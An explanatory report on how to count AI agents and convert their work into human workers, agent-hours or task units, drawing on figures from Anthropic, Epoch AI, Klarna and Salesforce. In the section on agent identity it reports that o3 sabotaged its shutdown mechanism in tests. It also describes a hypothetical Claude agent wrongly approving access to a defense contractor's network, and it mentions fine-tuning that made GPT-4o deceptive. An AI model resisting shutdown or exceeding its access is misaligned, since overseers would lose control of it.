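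Anthropic's other figures narrow this range. Mint reports that one of the company's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. If each transcript records one run on the main platform, there were at least 100,000 runs a week. With 30,000 running at once, the average run lasted no more than about two days. The system presumably flags only a small share of transcripts. If it flags one in a hundred, there were 10 million runs a week, and the average run lasted about 30 minutes. These estimates would be too low if long runs fill several transcripts, but runs of minutes or hours seem much more likely than runs of weeks.

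Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from the same 30,000 places on the platform, each agent made one decision about every 80 seconds on average. That is slow for software that can open a file or start a test almost instantly. Many of the 30,000 were probably waiting for a person, an experiment or another agent, so the number working at any moment may have been well below 30,000.

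According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. This figure is the number of agents involved in the incident, not the number running at once.

### Seventeen copies of Claude

Measuring either the stock or the flow of agents still requires deciding what counts as one agent. So far, one agent has meant one context that software opens and closes, which is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, ask whether there is a better definition.

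In one hypothetical, a user in 2030 lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, speed up her home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself. Some measure the network, while others consult a service that runs on an OpenAI model. Small agents based on Qwen, a Chinese model, examine the router and nearby access points, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them all. Three months later, the FBI knocks on her door because her home has been using a defense contractor's network. An agent that identified itself as Claude had approved the connection, but nobody recognizes that agent, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

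Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The Claudes might be one agent, because they began as identical copies, or 18, because each has its own task and memory. Later, they ask whether the copies are one agent or 17, which leaves out the Claude that started the others. The firm's average similarly depended on whether to include an agent that hands out work and waits.

Identifying an AI can serve two purposes. Thin identity connects each of an AI's actions to the human who is responsible for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own stable, coherent goals.

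Thin identity is fairly easy to apply to the firm with 10,000 tasks. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the firm looks up the session, finds the login and goes to the manager responsible for the invoice agent. The firm's three agents have three managers, or one if the same person runs them all, and splitting the tasks among subagents doesn't change that. The firm can find the responsible manager without knowing how many AIs it has, provided every subagent's log records who started it.

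The chain of records can break when a subagent uses another company's AI, as in the story. Arbel and colleagues note that people who make or use AI agents also have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because they risk liability for what the agents do. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to the rules that require banks to know their customers.

The argument for thick identity is that holding humans responsible won't always be enough. The responsible person may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, or may have taken reasonable care. Arbel and colleagues compare this with a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law punishes the employee, either alone or along with the company, because a company can't watch everyone all the time and the employee can choose not to kill. Arbel and colleagues think that capable AI agents, whether or not they are conscious, would also respond to penalties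 such as losing money or computing power if these interfered with the agents' goals.

A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. When Betty does something wrong, Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Punishing one still leaves the other free to succeed, so the law has to treat the two as one agent. Arbel and colleagues therefore count AI agents by looking for coherent sets of beliefs and desires, wherever these are.

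This rule is hard to apply to the firm. All of its instances share the same weights, and those that check invoices share the same instructions. But one invoice instance has read about a disputed price for steel, and another about a late delivery of paper. If every invoice instance wants the firm's invoices to be right, no matter which instance checks them, they might be a single agent, and the firm would have three agents in all. If all the firm's instances simply want to help the firm, it might have only one agent.

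Each instance's goal might instead be to finish its own invoice. Arbel and colleagues call such a goal indexical, and give the example of someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and won't be satisfied if a friend does it instead. If the instances have indexical goals, the firm has 10,000 agents a day. Once it splits each task among five subagents, the count rises to 50,000 if each subagent's goal covers only its own part, but stays at 10,000 if the five share a goal.

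The firm's records can't show how many agents there are, and experiments haven't settled the question. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more often. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models care about their copies.

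That is possible, but the warning may also have made the shutdown sound more dramatic, or prompted the model to imitate stories about AIs that fight for survival. The same researchers found that o3 resisted less when their instruction to allow the shutdown said "the machine" instead of "yourself". If a goal changes this much with the wording, it is a poor basis for dividing 10,000 instances into agents.

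Arbel and colleagues accept that nobody has solved the problem. Agents based on different companies' models can work towards one goal, and an agent can keep working after a provider replaces its model and the firm rewrites its instructions. Two instances may also behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers can't yet reliably determine an agent's goals from its model's weights. As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called the "algorithmic corporation", which would give AI agents a reason to sort themselves into units that the law can recognize.

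### Does each conversation have its own mind?

Beckmann and Butlin look for an answer inside the model. They ask which parts of an AI system, if any, we should treat as minds, partly because anyone who wants to protect AI welfare would need to know what to protect. They do not claim that such minds exist.

One of their candidates is the virtual instance, the model at work on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. They prefer it to the model as a whole, which behaves very differently in different conversations, and to the physical machine, which may serve many conversations at once. They also argue that the cache makes each conversation more unified than its text suggests. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found that it had represented the word "rabbit" before it started the line. The cache carried this plan forward as Claude wrote.

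If another model takes over halfway through the line, it can't use the old cache and has to read the text from the beginning. It may then plan a different ending. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds in a conversation that switches models. The philosopher David Chalmers counts one, because he counts by conversation thread, and the thread continues from one model to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin then consider personas, the characters a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to character traits. Pushing a model's activity along one of these "persona vectors" can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters, from librarian to ghost. In one model, four directions explained 70% of the variation between the characters. After another team trained GPT-4o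 on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of their test questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation in which a model had started to claim it was conscious. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then edited only the cache, moving its record of the model's earlier replies back towards the assistant persona. After that, the model called itself a language model all ten times.

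These results suggest two more ways to count. On what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, there is one mind for each stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps the same persona. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in the model that produces a persona, so it counts as one mind however many conversations use it.

| What makes one agent or mind | Count for the firm in a day | After it splits each task among five subagents |
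|---|---|---|
| A human who answers for the action (thin identity) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| A coherent set of beliefs and desires (thick identity) | 1, 3 or 10,000, depending on whether instances share goals | 1, 3, 10,000 or 50,000 |
| The model at work on one conversation (virtual instance) | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| One persona within one conversation (instance-persona) | 10,000, or more if any change persona | 50,000 or more |
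| The machinery behind a persona (model-persona) | 1, if all stay in the assistant persona | 1 |

Under the model-persona view, two firms that rent the same model from the same provider may be using the same mind. If each firm reports one mind, a statistician who adds up their reports could count the same mind twice.

Most of the evidence on personas is still thin. Only Lu and colleagues have mapped models' personas in this way, and they used models smaller than the leading ones. Beckmann and Butlin call their own experiments preliminary and don't choose among the virtual instance view and the two persona views. They also cite philosophers who think the right way to count may depend on the context.

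### Perhaps there is no stable agent to count

Perrier and Bennett doubt that agents built on language models have clear boundaries. They set four conditions for treating something as an agent: an observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents, it must remain the same agent during a run, it must remain the same agent from one run to the next, and it must not contradict itself.

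The firm's invoice agent does not clearly meet several of these criteria. It shares its model with the e-mail agent and may also share tools and stored notes. Perrier and Bennett ask whether two agents with the same model and different memories are two agents or two views of one system. A model's output is also partly random, and a small change in the instructions can change it a lot. If 97 of 100 instances approve a disputed invoice and three reject it, it isn't clear that "the invoice agent" has a view on it.

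Some of this now looks too pessimistic. Arbel and colleagues report that by January 2026, AI systems could complete programming tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, which an agent could hardly do if it kept losing track of its goal. But this only shows that an agent can stay consistent within a single run. The 97 approvals and three rejections come from separate runs, so the difficulty remains.

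Perrier and Bennett also describe how a corporation, which has no body, remains the same corporation after all its staff have changed because stable legal practices treat it as one. A firm could do something similar for its agents by giving each configured agent an entry in a register, with a name, an owner and a record of changes. If the register listed three agents, the firm would have exactly three, even though the count depends on its own rules. A catalogue can also set its own rules for what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) combines those parts of the competing definitions that bear on a system's potential economic and scientific impact.

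A register would not make the agents reliable. Perrier and Bennett recommend testing how far an agent stays the same over time, both before and after a firm deploys it. The firm could run a simple version of this test by sending the invoice agent the same invoices every month and recording how often its verdicts change. It would learn more about the agent this way than by deciding whether it has three agents or 10,000.

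### Which purposes need one answer?

A firm doesn't need a theory of what makes one agent for most everyday purposes. To suspend a faulty agent, it needs the agent's login. To avoid overloading its provider, it needs the peak number of instances running at once and a rule for those waiting. To find the person responsible for a payment, it needs a record linking each run to a person. The firm can use a different count for each purpose without contradicting itself.

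Many firms want two people to approve a large payment, so that one can catch the other's mistake. Two instances of the invoice agent would satisfy a rule requiring two agents, but they would probably miss the same mistakes because they have the same weights and instructions. For independent checking, it makes sense to count them as one. The invoice agent and the e-mail agent aren't fully independent either, because they use the same model.

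A single answer to how many agents there are matters more when people want to punish an AI or make it promises. A court that penalized an AI agent would have to know which instances shared its goals. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. That promise can reassure a model only if the weights are what it wants to preserve. If each conversation is a separate agent with its own goals, keeping the weights does nothing for an agent whose conversation has ended.

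The count is even more important if AI systems have interests that matter morally, because a policy for the firm's agents might then affect one being or 50,000 a day. None of the theories above yet settles the number, which could also be zero.

Rules that set an amount per agent need a definite unit too, though lawmakers could choose one without settling the philosophical question. Under a fee of one dollar a day per agent, the firm would pay $3 if lawmakers counted configured agents, about $42 if they counted the average number running at once, and $50,000 if they counted subagent runs. In the last case, the firm could avoid the fee and still check every invoice by going back to one instance per task.

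## Can AI work be converted into human workers or hours?

A firm can avoid deciding what counts as one agent by measuring how much work its agents do, in units that outsiders already know. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI work judged equal to what one person would do in the same period. An agent-hour is an hour of running time by one agent or subagent. The firm with 10,000 tasks a day uses 1,000 agent-hours a day, no matter how many subagents share the work.

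To report AI labor as human-equivalent workers, a firm needs a rate for converting AI work into human work. Reporting it in agent-hours instead requires a rule for deciding when an agent is running.

### OpenAI's 7 million digital workers

Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers", its term for human-equivalent workers. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, and Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative.

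The calculation divides the number of tokens OpenAI's models generate in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day. Epoch AI estimated the daily total in two ways, the first based on hardware. OpenAI's capacity for running models was roughly equal to 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

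The other approach started with usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and businesses that call the model from their own software would add 25%, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Four thousand tokens is about 3,000 words, far more than most users see in a reply, so the assumption presumably includes the reasoning that GPT-5 writes before it answers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion.

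It also converted a person's day into tokens in two ways. One used thinking speed. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 182,000 words in eight hours, or roughly 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The alternative method compares finished work. METR has tested AI systems on software tasks and recorded how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour workday of such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would then equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. The final estimate of 7 million combines both methods and falls within this range.

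Earlier estimates compared computing power instead. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day equal those of about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says its own estimate of 7 million digital workers is around 500 times larger, but it is only 70 times larger. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, so it may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

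The comparison also assumes that the 116,000 brains run 24 hours a day while the digital workers work only eight. The same computing power could run 347,000 brains for eight hours a day, and the 7 million digital workers are about 20 times that number.

| Method | What one person's day is worth | Workers OpenAI could deploy | Compared with 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 240,000 tokens | About 80 million | 11 times as many |
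| Software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million | From a third as many to over three times as many |
| Brain computation, 24 hours | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations | About 116,000 | One sixtieth |
| Brain computation, 8 hours | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations | About 347,000 | One twentieth |

### Why the methods disagree

Each method treats people and machines as equal in a different respect: thought, finished work or computation. GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens on a workday of software tasks as a person thinks in a day, so counting tokens of thought gives 3 to 33 times as many workers as counting finished work. Tasks such as translation would shift the answer the other way because, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need. OpenAI could therefore use the same chips to deploy more than 80 million translators but perhaps only a few million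 programmers.

The methods also respond differently when a model becomes more efficient. Suppose a new model did the same tasks with half as many tokens. OpenAI's output would fall to 9.5 trillion tokens a day, and the thought method would give 40 million workers instead of 80 million, even though users got just as much done. The task method would still give 2.4 to 24 million, because a workday of tasks would also take half the tokens. This is a good reason to prefer the task method, but that method requires data on how long people take to do the tasks in question. METR's tasks all involve software, whereas people ask ChatGPT for help with almost anything.

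The inputs have also changed since 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If its capacity grew at the same rate for another year and nothing else changed, the 7 million figure would have risen to about 15 million.

The number of tokens per task has probably changed too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. By the thought method, the median legal employee's digital staff grew thirteenfold, but it is unlikely that legal employees got thirteen times as much done.

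### From digital workers to jobs

None of these estimates shows how many people AI could replace. Epoch AI's covers only tasks that AI can already do, and most jobs also include tasks it can't. Suppose AI can do 60% of the work in each of ten people's jobs. It then counts as six human-equivalent workers, but the firm can manage with four people only if those four can do the remaining work from all ten jobs. If the ten work in different cities, or each has a skill the others lack, the firm may still need all of them.

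The estimate also describes what OpenAI could do with its hardware. The 19 trillion tokens a day presumably include millions of answers to homework questions and recipe requests, so OpenAI could supply employers with 7 million digital workers only if it stopped serving its other users.

Whether 7 million digital workers is a lot depends on the comparison. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, but the world's working population is hundreds of times larger than 7 million. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the leading AI developers employ only about 10,000 people altogether, and suggests that the digital workers could therefore have an outsized effect if the developers used them for AI research.

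### An agent worth 40 people, and an assistant worth 700

Firms also convert the work of single systems into human workers or hours. These claims should be easier to test, because people often did the work before and someone may have recorded how long it took.

About 200 Prosus staff use an agent to prepare for restaurant meetings, and Prosus says it does the work of 40 full-time employees. Forty people work about 80,000 hours a year, so if each user runs the agent once on each of 250 working days, each run must replace 1.6 hours of work. The claim therefore assumes that each of the 200 would spend a fifth of the working week preparing without the agent. If they would instead have spent 20 minutes before each meeting and gone in less well informed, the agent saves the time of about eight people. Prosus wouldn't need 40 more employees without the agent in that case, though better meetings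 may still make it worth having.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim of this kind. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant, after one month in service, was doing the work of 700 full-time human customer service agents. The assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Customers were resolving their problems in under two minutes, down from 11.

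Those figures imply that each of the 700 people would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month, or one every three minutes. If each conversation had instead taken a person 11 minutes, Klarna would have needed about 2,500 people. The 11 minutes probably included time customers spent waiting, and customer service staff often handle several chats at once, so 700 may well be the fairer number. But Klarna did not explain the conversion in its announcement, and it could have claimed more than three times as many workers with a different but equally reasonable baseline.

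In late 2025 Klarna raised the figure to 853. By then it had started recruiting people for customer service again. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, its chief executive, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

Klarna's human headcount cannot confirm the claim. It fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,000 in 2025, largely because the company did not replace people who left, and many of those jobs had nothing to do with customer service. Outside contractors employed much of Klarna's customer service staff, so jobs the assistant replaced there would not have appeared in Klarna's headcount.

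### An 80% success rate can save 20% of the work

A claim like Klarna's can also be wrong because it ignores the work that people still do. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which examines agents that take over checks and approvals, warns against reading an agent's success rate as the share of human labor it removes. The paper counts the hours people still spend handling the cases the agent passes to them, reviewing some of the others, repairing mistakes and maintaining the system.

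Suppose a firm has 1,000 cases a month that used to take people 500 hours. The 800 simple cases took 15 minutes each, and the 200 hard ones took an hour and a half each. An agent now handles all the simple cases.

| | Human hours before | Human hours after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hard cases at 90 minutes | 300 | 300 |
| 800 simple cases at 15 minutes | 200 | None |
| Review of the agent's work, 3 minutes per simple case | None | 40 |
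| Repair of 20 mistakes at 2 hours each | None | 40 |
| Maintenance of the system | None | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 400 |

If an AI agent handles 80% of a firm's cases but saves only 20% of the 500 hours spent on them, the firm saves 100 hours. Multiplying the 500 hours by 80% would give a saving of 400. Klarna's assistant handled two thirds of the company's chats, but the remaining third may have included most of the difficult ones.

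*The Last Human Gate* suggests a check that a firm can run before deployment: take past cases with recorded human hours, apply the rule that will decide which cases go to people, and add up the hours spent on the cases the rule would send to them. The paper also points out that work does not disappear when a firm moves it to another department or job title. If Klarna's marketing staff had answered customers' calls, for example, the customer service department would have shrunk by more than the work did.

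Counting hours also leaves out the harm an agent causes. If an agent wrongly approves a payment and nobody notices, nobody spends time fixing the mistake, so the agent looks more efficient.

A claim about saved hours is more useful when the firm publishes how long the task took before AI. The 9,000 hours a year that BNY's contract assistant saves equal 4.5 full-time employees if a review used to take four hours. A reader who thinks it took two hours can recalculate the savings as 1.5 employees. McKinsey's 1.5 million saved hours would equal 750 full-time employees, far fewer than its 25,000 agents, but McKinsey has not shown how it estimated the hours.

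### Anthropic's agent-hours

Agent-hours can be counted without estimating what people would have done. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports six agent-hours for every human hour at the company. The study, which Anthropic published in October 2026, combined company records with surveys and 17 interviews.

According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, the study assumes each person works 40 hours a week. It counts AI hours by adding up the running time of agents and subagents, including time spent generating text and actively using tools, but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes.

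In March 2026, the total hours of all Anthropic's agents passed human hours for the first time, according to a passage from the study in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* This total includes both interactive agents, which employees direct, and autonomous agents, which run without that direction. The six-to-one ratio is for August and covers only interactive agents. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* confirms that it leaves out autonomous agents, so the ratio for all agents must have been higher. Because the March and August figures cover different groups of agents, the change between them is not a growth rate for either group. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* gives six to one as the ratio for AI agents in general.

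Accounts of the study also differ on whose hours are compared with the agents' hours. Wilmers and colleagues refer to employees' hours, while Diario TI and Business Today refer to the hours of people who use the agents. If a tenth of the staff used no agents, a ratio of six agent hours to one human hour among users would be 5.4 to one across the company.

At six agent-hours for every human hour, an employee who works 40 hours a week has 240 agent-hours. The employee could reach that by running six agents throughout the working week, or by keeping between one and two running day and night. In research organizations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Reaching that ratio takes four or five agents running day and night. Even if it does very little, a single agent running nonstop logs 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees.

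Assuming a 40-hour week probably overstates the ratio, since people at fast-growing AI companies often work longer. If Anthropic's staff worked 60 hours a week, 240 agent-hours would be four per human hour.

### Do short waits count?

About 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for people to give new instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead reports that people cause 80% of session delays. Diario TI, Business Today and Wallstreetcn all describe the figure as a share of session time, which is probably right. The difference matters because an agent could work nearly all the time even if people cause most of its delays.

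It is less clear whether the total of agent-hours includes waits of under 30 minutes. Diario TI's reference to generating text and actively using tools suggests that only working time counts. But the study specifically excludes waits of over 30 minutes, which would be unnecessary if no waiting counted, so shorter waits probably do count. In OpenAI's measure of running time for Codex, Johnston and colleagues also include gaps of up to 30 minutes. They add overlapping turns together, which gives a median of 2.5 hours a day and a 99th percentile of about 71 hours.

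Agents at Anthropic worked between 1.2 and six hours for each human hour, depending on how much of the six agent-hours was waiting. They worked six if those hours include no waiting, and 1.2 if the hours include short waits and all of the waiting came in short waits, since 80% of the six hours would then be waiting. The true figure is probably in between, because some waits last through lunch or overnight and the 30-minute rule excludes them. If short waits count and made up half of the waiting time, for example, agents worked two hours for each human hour.

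Agents also spend time waiting for computing jobs to finish. *Athanor* (2026) describes AI agents that spent four days running experiments on training language models. The campaign took about 416 agent-hours, but the agents were reasoning or using tools for only about 37 of those hours (9%). The median agent turn lasted four seconds, while a typical training job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes. A rule that counts waits of up to 30 minutes as work would include the evaluation but not the training job, unless the firm treated the running job as active tool use. The campaign amounts to more than ten 40-hour weeks if all agent-hours count, but less than one if only the hours spent reasoning or using tools count.

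An employee who spent 91% of the week waiting would be a serious waste of money, but the *Athanor* agents used no tokens while they waited, and GPUs sat idle for lack of an agent's instructions less than 1% of the time. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, a firm has little reason to want more agent-hours.

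### Seven digital workers each, or less than one

Agents wait for people partly because they write more than people can read. The Anthropic study estimated how long an employee in each department would need to read a week's output from their agents, at 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token. Reversing that calculation converts the reading times, which Hochstein lists, back into tokens. Dividing the tokens by 1.2 million, which is Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens of human thought a day over a five-day week, gives the number of digital workers.

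| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Tokens a week | Digital workers per employee, by speed of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 240,000 | 0.2 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 520,000 | 0.4 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 860,000 | 0.7 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 8.5 million | 7 |

Converting AI work into human workers or hours gives different results depending on the method. The thought method gives each engineer or researcher the equivalent of seven digital workers. The task method gives between 0.2 and 2.1, if Claude needs about as many tokens for software tasks as GPT-5 did. In the research organizations, there are 19 agent-hours for every human hour, though those organizations may not exactly match the department in the table. To impress investors, a company could choose the measure that gives the largest number.

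None of these measures subtracts the human time that the agents take up. The share of interactive sessions devoted to directing and monitoring agents, which the study calls "meta-work", rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Some of this work is having one agent review another's output, which adds the reviewing agent's hours to the total. A firm could therefore increase its agent-hours by having its agents check each other more often.

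### Output and jobs at Anthropic

Output per person gives a rough check on these conversions. Financial Express reports that in May 2026, each accounts payable employee processed 1.4 times as many invoices as in December 2025, and each legal employee processed 3.1 times as many contracts. If AI caused all of the increase, it added the equivalent of 0.4 workers per accounts payable employee and 2.1 per legal employee, at their earlier pace. Code changes per engineer rose 5.1 times, but the amount of finished software may not have grown as much.

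AI probably didn't cause all of it. NDTV reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and a growing company may simply have had more invoices for each clerk to process. To separate the effects, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't yet. The adopters' output rose sharply. But the engineers chose when to adopt, and those with the most ambitious projects may have had the most reason to start early, as Diario TI notes.

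The researchers also checked whether the extra code was worse. They compared code that agents and people had written for the same employee, in the same month and in the same part of the codebase. As far as the researchers could measure, agents' code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is reassuring, but code can last 90 days and still be hard to maintain.

Anthropic's agents logged more hours than its staff while the staff was growing rapidly. Technical hiring rose, but the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. In an April survey, about one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software engineers said they had cut back on hiring because of AI. Some junior applicants may therefore have missed out on jobs because of AI, but the six-to-one ratio can't be used to estimate how many.

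### 600 tasks in 60, 120 or 180 agent-hours

Agent-hours, like the number of agents running at once, can change when the amount of work does not. Suppose a firm's agents complete 600 tasks a week at 12 minutes each, for a total of 120 agent-hours. The firm then switches to a model that is twice as fast, and the total falls to 60. Later it has the faster model attempt each task three times and keeps the best result, and the total rises to 180. A person would need 30 minutes for each task, or 300 hours in total, in all three cases.

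| How the firm does the 600 tasks | Agent-hours | Agent-hours as 40-hour weeks | Human-equivalent workers at 30 minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 120 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Faster model, one attempt | 60 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Faster model, three attempts | 180 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Original model, one attempt, counting a 10-minute wait for approval | 220 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The firm gets 600 finished tasks each week in every row. If it reported agent-hours, its AI workforce would seem to halve when it bought a better model, then triple when it started running each task three times and keeping one result. The extra attempts may improve quality, but agent-hours don't measure that improvement.

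The human-equivalent figure stays at 7.5 because it depends only on the number of finished tasks and the 30 minutes a person takes for each. The firm can count the tasks every week, but it can time people only while they still do the work. If agents have handled these tasks for five years, the 30 minutes will reflect how staff worked five years earlier, with the tools they had then.

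## Would completed tasks be a better unit?

The number of finished tasks, unlike agent-hours, doesn't change when a firm switches to a faster model. A firm that reports finished tasks doesn't have to decide what one agent is, or whether waiting counts as work. Its customers care more about whether their refund arrived than how many instances worked on it.

A firm that counts completed tasks must decide what one task is, which is nearly as hard as deciding what one agent is. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, publishes a count of tasks every quarter.

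### Salesforce's agentic work unit

Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* (2026) defines the unit as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent". The task can be processing a prompt (a message or instruction to the model), completing a reasoning chain (the steps the model works through before it answers) or invoking a tool (other software the agent uses, for example to look up an order).

Salesforce introduced the unit because, in its view, tokens measure how much an AI talks rather than what it gets done. This is a fair complaint, because a long-winded model uses more tokens to give the same answer.

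In its results for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on 30 April 2026, Salesforce (2026) reported 3.8 billion units. This is easy to mistake for the quarter's work, but it is the total to date. The quarter itself contributed 1.6 billion, according to Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*

| Quarter | Units in the quarter | Units to date | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
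| November 2025 to January 2026 | 771 million | 2.4 billion | Agentforce (Salesforce's platform for AI agents) and Slack (its workplace chat service) |
| February to April 2026 | 1.6 billion | 3.8 billion | Agentforce and Slack |
| May to July 2026 | 3.2 billion | 7.0 billion | Agentforce and Slack |
| August to October 2026 | 7.2 billion | 15.2 billion | The Salesforce platform, now including the agents Fin and Qualified |

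The rows don't quite add up. Adding 1.6 billion to 2.4 billion gives 4.0 billion instead of 3.8 billion, and rounding explains only part of the gap. Subtracting the latest quarter's figure from the latest total leaves 8.0 billion, a billion more than Salesforce (2026) reported in August.

Most of that billion comes from a revision. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) notes that Salesforce compared its 7.2 billion with 4 billion "on a restated basis", although it had first reported 3.2 billion for the previous quarter. The new products probably explain the change. Salesforce was right to restate the old figure, because growth was 80% from the restated figure but would have looked like 125% from the original. However, a reader who had only the two press releases would have calculated 125%.

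### 7,500 tokens per unit

Salesforce also reported that it had processed 28.6 trillion tokens by the end of April. That works out to about 7,500 tokens, or roughly 5,600 words, for each of the 3.8 billion units.

Dividing the tokens by the units makes sense only if both totals cover the same products. The units cover Agentforce and Slack, but the press release doesn't specify which products the tokens came from. On the earnings call, Salesforce described the tokens as "converted" into the units, which suggests that the products match. If 30% of the tokens came from other products, the average would fall to about 5,300 tokens per unit.

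The token total covers much more than Agentforce. Salesforce's *CRM Q3 FY26 Earnings Press Release* put Agentforce's tokens at just over 3.2 trillion in late 2025. CustomerThink's *The Illusion of Value* gives the company's total a few months later as over 19 trillion. The total then rose by 9.6 trillion in the quarter to April, which Salesforce called growth of 152%, so the quarter before must have added about 3.8 trillion. Subtracting that from the 19 trillion leaves about 15 trillion from before November 2025, nearly five times what Salesforce had reported for Agentforce.

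In the quarter to April, tokens grew by 152% and units by 111%, so the average unit took about 19% more tokens than in the quarter before. Salesforce expects to get more work from fewer tokens in the long run, though it also expects complex tasks to need more. The rise could therefore mean that agents were doing harder work or doing the same work less efficiently. The highlights of Salesforce's next two quarterly releases included no token total, so outsiders can't see what happened afterwards.

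An average also hides a wide range of tasks. Service agents, which deal with customers, produced 232 million of the quarter's 1.6 billion units, or about 15%. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* attributes 734 million units to Agentforce agents as of April 2026. If that is a total to date, about four fifths of the 3.8 billion came from elsewhere, presumably largely from Slack, where Salesforce's AI searches messages and summarizes files. The typical unit may therefore be closer to summarizing a file than to resolving a customer's complaint.

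### One resolved case or seven units

ERP Today's *Salesforce Pushes ‘Agentic Enterprise’ Vision with Telecom AI Agents* gives examples of what counts as one unit: updating a customer record, triggering a workflow or resolving a support case. Updating a record may take a second. A support case may involve a long conversation and several record updates, and it isn't clear whether those updates also count as units.

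Suppose a customer writes that her parcel is on its way to her old address. An agent reads her message, looks up the order, checks the parcel's location in the courier's system, works out whether there is time to redirect it, changes the address in her record and sends the courier a new instruction. She writes back to say thank you, and the agent reads that too. This is one unit if we count resolved cases, but seven if we count prompts (two), reasoning chains (one) and tool uses (four).

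Now suppose a developer replaces the tool that changes an address with separate tools for the street, the city and the postcode. The same case then counts as nine units. If the courier's system rejects the first instruction and the agent resends it, the count may rise to ten. As with subagents, splitting a job raises the total without giving the customer anything extra.

The unit can also count mistakes. Analysts quoted on longform.social say that it "measures execution rather than accuracy", since a triggered workflow counts as one unit whatever the result. An agent that redirected the parcel to the wrong city would log as many units as an agent that sent it to the right one, and more if the customer had to write again.

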